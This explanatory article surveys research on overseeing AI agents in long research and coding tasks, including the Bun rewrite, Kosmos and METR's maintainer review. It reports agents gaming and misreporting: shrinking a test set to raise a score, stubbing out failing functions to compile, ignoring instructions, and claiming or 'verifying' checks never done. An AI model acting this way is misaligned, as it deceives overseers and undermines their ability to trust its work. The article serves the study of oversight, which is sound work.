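The researcher gives the agent a question, the code and data, and notes on what people have already tried. The agent asks clarifying questions and writes the project's instructions into a file, which it reads at the start of every session so the researcher doesn't have to repeat them. It also keeps a to-do list of open questions and unverified claims, and a report with the goal, method, result and analysis of each experiment. Compaction removes details from the agent's context, so the agent rereads the report,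 the list and the log of code changes whenever its context is reset.

The instructions include ten general rules, each a response to a failure Zimmer and colleagues had seen. In one case, the agent reduced the number of test samples to save time, which happened to improve its score and made the comparison with other methods unfair. In another, it ran out of memory and concluded that the method didn't work on large problems, when the cause was a fixable inefficiency in the code. The rules now forbid changes to the evaluation and require the agent to investigate a crash before abandoning a method. Zimmer and colleagues chose their own case studies and don't report the same projects without the rules, so it's hard to tell how much the rules help.

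With a written report, the researcher can check progress when it suits her. But reading about 40 experiments for ten minutes each takes almost seven hours, and she also has to verify the important ones. Zimmer and colleagues warn that written proofs need manual inspection, that a subtle bug can invalidate a conclusion, and that agents may invent references. They also could not guarantee that the training method from the 20-hour session was new, because the agent had found several recent papers with similar ideas.

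Researchers may need to check references more than once. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers who use AI in their writing. One described copying titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to verify them. When a model revised a text, it sometimes moved a citation from one claim to another, so a reference that was correct in the first draft could be wrong in the second.

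### Two papers that experts rejected

Zimmer and colleagues judged the work of their own agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. It gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

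The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm that detects, without the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and credit for renting processors. It could also start subagents.

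The agents did all of the engineering, including repairing rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce their results. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. A supervisor who shared that expectation would have watched the engineering, which went well.

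The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They acknowledged a few interesting minor findings and reasonable initial ideas, but objected to the choice of experiments and the agents' conclusions. In the alarm project, the agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that they gave no advantage, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who worked on the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the personality project, David Africa found that the agent's main traits looked hand-picked and that one of its measures might be circular.

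Automatic tests could not have found these faults, because the code ran and the results were reproducible. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the experts. One pointed out that failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out success with others. But the AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, while the experts could tell which faults were fatal. The agents responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

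The AI reviewers were also too lenient. The agents' own review system mostly returned "weak reject" for papers the experts considered clearly unacceptable, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

An early check by a person might have helped more than any number of reviews at the end. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The alarm agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with over 100 hours left. A supervisor who checked on the second morning could have told it to test them properly. The agent might not have done so, however, because both agents ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore and how long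 the paper could be. Both were able to keep a research log throughout, so written records don't ensure that an agent follows its instructions.

The runs offer some encouraging evidence about agents that check one another. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent, which had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five. People reading the logs may have missed other errors that the lead agent also missed. Still, this is a better record than in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, where agents rarely acted on contrary evidence.

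Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw many of the same failures. This agent found a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas the first agent had mostly tested its ideas on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and started scaling up its best idea only when most of the money was gone.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's organisers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases could have lowered the scores, but the agents' own review system never accepted either paper. The results also provide little evidence about well-defined tasks, such as those OpenAI assigns to its "research intern".

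Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because grading at this depth takes experts on the question days of work. A firm could start ten such runs at once for $30,000 in model fees, but would then need weeks of specialists' time to learn whether any had succeeded.

### Correct results, wrong conclusions

An earlier evaluation also found that agents were weakest at drawing conclusions from their results. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, about 200 agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. They share their findings through a common record, which the system uses to plan the next tasks and write reports.

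Scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports. They did their own analysis or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers on which Kosmos had based each statement. Mitchener and colleagues give the results as percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
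| Synthesis, which interprets the two together | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A reader with little time should start by checking the syntheses, which make up less than a fifth of the statements but contain 8 of the 21 errors. The other 83 statements are usually right but contain the remaining 13 errors, and a synthesis probably takes longer to check than a single number.

A study of mice shows how a correct analysis can still lead to an unsupported conclusion. Cooling had protected the animals' brains from injury, and Kosmos looked for the reason in measurements of their brain chemistry. Its figures for the 15 most affected substances nearly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. It then concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. But the scientists had measured only how much of each substance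 was present, not how fast the brain was making it, so the data could not rule out new production. Kosmos links each statement to its code or to a paper, but checking the code would not have revealed this problem because the code worked correctly.

These figures describe a 2025 system, and its developer ran the evaluation and chose the reports. The evaluation included only 19 syntheses, so the true accuracy of syntheses could be from about 36% to 77%. Scientists who worked with Edison estimated that a run did about six months' worth of their research, but their estimate doesn't subtract the time needed to find the fifth of the statements that were wrong.

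### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, software can check the reasoning itself. A *proof checker* such as Lean uses a formal language in which every definition, statement and proof step has an exact meaning. Once a person or a model has written a theorem and its proof in this language, a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step doesn't, regardless of who wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

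A Lean proof is a much stronger check than those in most of Zimmer and colleagues' mathematical projects because it covers every case that the theorem covers. In one project, the agent extended a theorem used to speed up a search for optimal solutions. It tested the result with 2,387 symbolic and 487 numerical checks, and found that it had written one bound the wrong way round. Such tests are useful, but they can miss an error that appears only in cases nobody tried.

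Formal checking could also keep oversight time nearly flat as tasks get longer. A referee needs far longer to read a 200-page proof than a 20-page one. With a formal proof, she can leave the steps to the software and read only the theorem, the definitions it uses, and a list of anything the proof assumes without proving. She needs the list because Lean lets authors leave gaps with a placeholder or add their own assumptions. The theorem may take no longer to read even when the proof is ten times as long.

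The checker doesn't verify that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Lean's standard conventions make a mismatch easy to miss. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero, so a formula can look familiar but mean something else. A definition may also accidentally describe objects that can't exist, which makes any claim about them provable.

An accurate formal theorem can also be narrower than the paper's summary of it. In another of Zimmer and colleagues' projects, an agent worked out how slowly a standard optimisation method can converge on a family of shapes described by a number p. Its argument covers p of 3 or more, while the cases between 2 and 3 remain open. If a paper claimed the result for every p above 2 but its formal proof covered only p of 3 or more, Lean would accept the proof even though the paper claimed more than was proved. Somebody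 who understands the subject therefore has to compare the paper's claim with the formal theorem.

Comparing a formal statement with the original is easier for competition problems, because the organisers have already published the question. Zimmer and colleagues cite AxiomMath, a company that says its system produced Lean-checked solutions to every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. A new theorem may have no agreed statement to compare the formal version with.

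A person also has to decide whether a correct theorem is worthwhile, since it may be trivial or already known under another name. In the framework proposed in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026), finishing the required checks doesn't oblige a researcher to present a claim. The researcher still has to assess the claim's support and importance, and someone has to take responsibility for presenting it.

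This work can grow quickly. Suppose a model writes 500 mathematical manuscripts, each with a formal proof that Lean accepts. At an hour per manuscript, one person would need more than 12 weeks to compare the theorems with the claims in the manuscripts. If a specialist needed two working days per result to judge whether it is new and important, judging all 500 would take about four and a half years.

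## Rewriting Bun: automatic checks in place of reading the code

Very little software comes with a formal proof, but when someone rewrites a working program, the old version shows what the new one should do. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second would have taken 280 hours, longer than the 264 hours in 11 days.

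In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he came to trust code that he could not have read in full. He has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language where programmers must release memory themselves. Forgetting to do so wastes memory, and releasing it twice or too early can crash the program. Rust handles much of this automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs with such mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year for the rewrite, and says the team would never have spent that year. Model usage cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

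### How the work was divided

Sumner translated everything at once and kept the Rust code as close to the Zig as he could, so that the same people could maintain it. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needs each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner read the guide and the table, since every later agent would work from them. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

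About 50 workflows followed, and most divided the roles the same way. One agent made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections.

| Stage | What the agents did | Main check besides the AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote the guide and the memory table | Sumner's own reading |
| Translation | Turned each Zig file into a Rust file | Comparison with the original file |
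| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | The Rust compiler |
| First runs | Got basic commands to work | Crash reports |
| Testing | Fixed failing tests on six platforms | Bun's existing test suite |

Two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a folder began shelving and discarding one another's unsaved changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and gave the agents four separate copies of the code. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

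In each case he corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the code. Each correction affects every agent that follows the instructions, so the time it takes him doesn't grow with the number of files. If he worked 12 hours a day for 11 days, and three engineer-years are about 6,000 hours, he got about 45 hours of work for each hour of his attention. In the earlier illustration, the figure never exceeded 10 when checking time grew with task length. But the 45 depends on his own estimate of the manual work, and it leaves out the repairs after the merge and the years people had spent writing the tests.

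### What he read, and what got through

For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows and read their output. He also read "a lot" of the code next to the original, though he didn't say how much, and checked whether the AI reviewers were finding real differences. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and that no agent had set them to be skipped. This was a sensible check because agents had already emptied functions to get the code to compile.

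The AI reviewers caught some errors that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code passed memory to a library, but Rust released the memory before the library had finished with it. The library would have used the released memory and then released it a second time. Sumner gives three examples and says there were many more, but he doesn't count the errors the reviewers missed.

At least 19 errors got past the reviewers, the compiler and over 60,000 tests, and the team had fixed all 19 by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes the expression from the version that users get. One such expression added a file to a list that Bun needed for live updates of web pages, so live updates worked in the developers' version but sometimes failed in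 the released one.

In another, more visible error, an agent temporarily set a limit to 64 where the original usually had 2,048, and called the value a stand-in in a comment. The value was never replaced, and large projects hit the lower limit. A search for "stand-in" would have found the error.

Early reports from users were good. Prisma, a database company, had experienced memory leaks and a connection problem with the old version, and one of its engineers said the Rust version handled the same situations perfectly. Claude Code has used the new Bun since 17 June. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed otherwise. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained the new version, although it was not yet in a regular Bun release. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so its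 switch is not an outside endorsement, but serious faults would have affected many people.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began *fuzzing* Bun's parsers around the clock, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to make them fail. Claude proposes fixes for the faults this finds, and people review the fixes.

### Why a working original makes checking easier

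Before anyone can check a program, someone usually has to decide what it should do. In a rewrite, the original program already defines nearly all of that. A reviewer who doubts a line of Rust can read the matching Zig, or run both versions on the same input and compare the results.

Bun's tests were also unusually well suited to checking the rewrite. They are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they test Bun from the outside and run unchanged whichever language Bun itself is written in. The people who wrote them were also not trying to get the new code accepted. When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

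The employee in the invoice job has no old download page to compare the new one with. If she did, its code would refer to the database of older invoices that she forgot to mention, and the agent translating that code would come across it.

A faithful copy can reproduce mistakes in the original and become outdated when the original changes. The agents copied at least one mistake from the Zig code, and that mistake became reachable when they also lowered the limit described above. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data transfer tool curl, pointed out in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that his project had made over 200 bug fixes in little more than three weeks, none of which were in the Rust rewrites of curl. Sumner avoided this problem because his team owned the original and could stop developing it.

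### Teams that forbid human review

Some teams apply the same idea to new software, where there is no original. Newman and colleagues quote a rule from the agent instructions of the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A team following this rule can find faults only through automatic checks, other agents, or running the program. Sumner was less strict, since he read part of the code and people still review later repairs.

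If reviewers fix 39% of silent defects, as in the experiments, and a busy company already approves much of its code without comment, banning human review may let through fewer extra defects than expected. A ban also forces a team to write tests it might otherwise put off.

Opponents object for different reasons. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, both require a person to review every change, for security and so that somebody is responsible for it. Others criticise the quality of the code such teams have published, or would keep people only for certain kinds of question. Newman and colleagues note that much of this debate rests on anecdotes and on claims by companies with something to sell.

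Their own survey gives some reason for caution. Of the developers who answered, 54% said that AI review missed important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have changed how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after merging it. Another said that reviewing code was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product. A team that gives up review needs some other way to keep that knowledge, or its members may be unable to judge whether the automatic checks still test the right things.

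### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often test results differ from people's judgments of agents' code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests. The code came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

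The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. METR had mixed the AI-written changes with 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged in the past, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

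Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem and others because they broke something else. Many of the rest had poor code quality, such as being needlessly long or ignoring the project's conventions. A team that never reads its code might not mind poor code quality, and METR says open-source standards may shift as agents write more of the code. But a change that doesn't solve the problem or breaks something else is faulty even if nobody reads the code, and the tests had missed these faults.

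METR warns against taking the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human authors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better. The maintainers judged old problems without their usual automatic checks, which could have swayed their decisions either way. They also overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models.

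The study is a poor guide to Bun. The human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, and the tests for each problem covered far less than Bun's suite, which exists largely to catch changes that break something else. But Bun's tests can't measure whether the new code is easy to maintain. Sumner's evidence for that is his own judgement that the Rust code feels very similar to the Zig, along with a sample of each.

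### When the checking agent makes the same mistake

Teams that remove people from review usually add more AI reviewers, which helps more when the reviewers miss different errors. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a dependence of one half, as in the earlier example based on Anchan and Sen's formula, 12% get past both.

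Agents are likely to miss the same things for several reasons. Two copies of one model have the same training, so if one overlooks a difference between Zig and Rust, the other probably will too. This may be why two reviewers comparing similar-looking lines missed the `debug_assert!` error. Agents may also work from the same material. If a planner gives the whole team the wrong question, a checker that sees only the planner's version will approve a good answer to the wrong question.

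Wang and colleagues found this second problem in their 95 failed runs. In 10 of them, the error began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task. They also labelled 44 runs as containing an incorrect verification. In 16 of these, the underlying error was something an agent had made up, in another 16 it was a bad decision, and in 6 it was a task corrupted in the hand-off. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

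These cases show that agents often approve one another's errors, but not how much of this comes from the models being alike. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same wrong results to checkers built on the same model and on different ones, and compare what each misses. Newman and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence. Developers in their study found it very useful to run several AI reviewers, or one reviewer several times, but some interviewees said the reviewers sometimes found the same issues.

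Sumner reduced the overlap by showing reviewers the proposed change without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and by telling them to assume the change was wrong. This stops a reviewer from adopting the author's argument, though the two still share their training. The compiler, the tests and the fuzzing probably did more to cover the reviewers' blind spots, because none of them depends on a language model's opinion of the code.

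### Where errors enter, and which checks reach them

People who can check only part of a long job need to know which part to check. Wang and colleagues found that most errors in their failed runs began while agents were planning or carrying out a step, and were usually false beliefs or bad plans. In 40 of the 95 runs, an agent made a wrong decision even though it had the information it needed. In 25, an agent made something up, for example by claiming to have done a check it never did, or by giving a tool a dummy password and accepting the tool's report of success.

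For each run, the AI annotator also judged which kinds of check could have seen the error and stopped it:

| Check | Runs it could have reached, of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 |
| Testing a belief against the outside world before acting on it | 41 |
| A rule for stopping runs that are stuck | 38 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |
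| Human review | 31 |
| Tests | 20 |

Tests rank last here, although they were central to the Bun rewrite. In most of these runs, agents tried to answer questions from the web, and nobody had a test suite for those questions. Fixing the requirements scores much higher and takes a person little time, because she can do it once, before the agents begin.

Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Similarly, when a lead agent detected that its team was stuck in a loop, it usually made a new plan but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, which then came back in a different form. A person who interrupts a stuck agent should therefore ask what it is assuming before telling it to try something else.

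### Checking only some of the steps

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, took a more experimental approach to choosing what to check. They ran over 100 workflows and deliberately introduced faults at each step, by changing an agent's instructions, removing part of its context, or replacing its output with a wrong one. They then measured how much worse the final result became. If y is the normal result and y′ the result after a fault at step n, the vulnerability of that step is the average loss in accuracy between the two:

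V(n) = average of Δ(y, y′) over the faults tried

Faults in the last step did the most damage, since no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, because a misunderstanding there spreads to every later step. Among the middle steps, those that combined results from several others were the most vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs, until its budget runs out. Sherlock raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checking, and its checking cost 26% less than that of a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error.

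This ranking is compatible with the finding that errors usually enter early, because the two studies measured different things. Ro and colleagues measured how much harm a fault does at a given step. Wang and colleagues traced failures back to where they began, and an early error has more time to cause a failure. Both studies give a reason to check the start of a job carefully.

Sherlock's checkers are language models, and its tests used small models as agents, so any saving in human time is an inference. Under its rule, the employee in the invoice job would check the finished pull request first, then the plan, and then the point where the two workers' code is combined. A person also has to allow for consequences, since a step that e-mails customers needs a check even if it has little effect on the final accuracy.

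Sherlock also lets later steps start before the check on an earlier one is finished, and discards their work if the check fails. This would help with the delay described at the start, when the plan waits 42 minutes in the employee's queue and four agents stand idle. If the two workers start anyway and she changes one plan in five, the firm wastes an average of about 17 minutes of agent time per plan (a fifth of the workers' combined 84 minutes) and gets the other four results up to 42 minutes sooner. The method suits work that is easy to undo, such as a change to a private copy of the code. But she might be more reluctant to reject a plan once the agents have built something from it.

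Ro and colleagues justify starting early partly by noting that, in many kinds of task, the checked output matched the original 60–80% of the time or more. But a checker that makes the same mistakes as the worker will also leave wrong answers unchanged, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself justify less checking.

### How much review does a system need?

Other ways of saving attention depend on knowing which results are doubtful. The insurance team in the survey of working systems sends low-confidence results to experts, and Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how to calculate how many results an expert has to see. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict with a confidence level. Verdicts that met a confidence threshold were accepted, and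 the rest were sent to a clinician.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% for agent and clinician together, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%, which would be a difference of 960 reviews in 10,000 audits. Sonnet 5 probably needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

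The calculation uses three quantities. Let c be the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

READY chooses the cheapest threshold on one set of cases and then tests it on another. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R reaches the target, so one lucky sample is less likely to mislead a buyer.

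But Chatrath and colleagues assumed the value of h and did not measure how well clinicians do. In an invented example, an agent is right 72.5% of the time. The firm accepts 70% of its answers, of which 80% are right, and sends the rest to a clinician. The agent is right on 55% of those harder cases. If 90% of them are right after review, the whole system is 83% reliable. If 70% are, it is 77% reliable. At 55%, review has not improved on the agent's own 72.5%. For the system to reach 76%, at least two-thirds of these cases must be right after review, before any allowance for statistical uncertainty. READY can report this minimum, and a hospital could then test whether its own staff meet it.

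Such a test should use the cases that the threshold sends for review, since they are probably harder than average. The hospital would also need to record how long each review takes, because a system that sends fewer cases could still take more of the clinicians' time if those cases are difficult. A target of 76% would still allow almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong.

Comparing thresholds takes little work here because the clinician sees a case only after the agent has finished, so the researchers can reuse the same recorded answers for every threshold. If a person can intervene during the run, each intervention changes what the agent does next. The evaluator then has to run or simulate the task again for every way of supervising it, which takes a lot of work when the task lasts hours or days.
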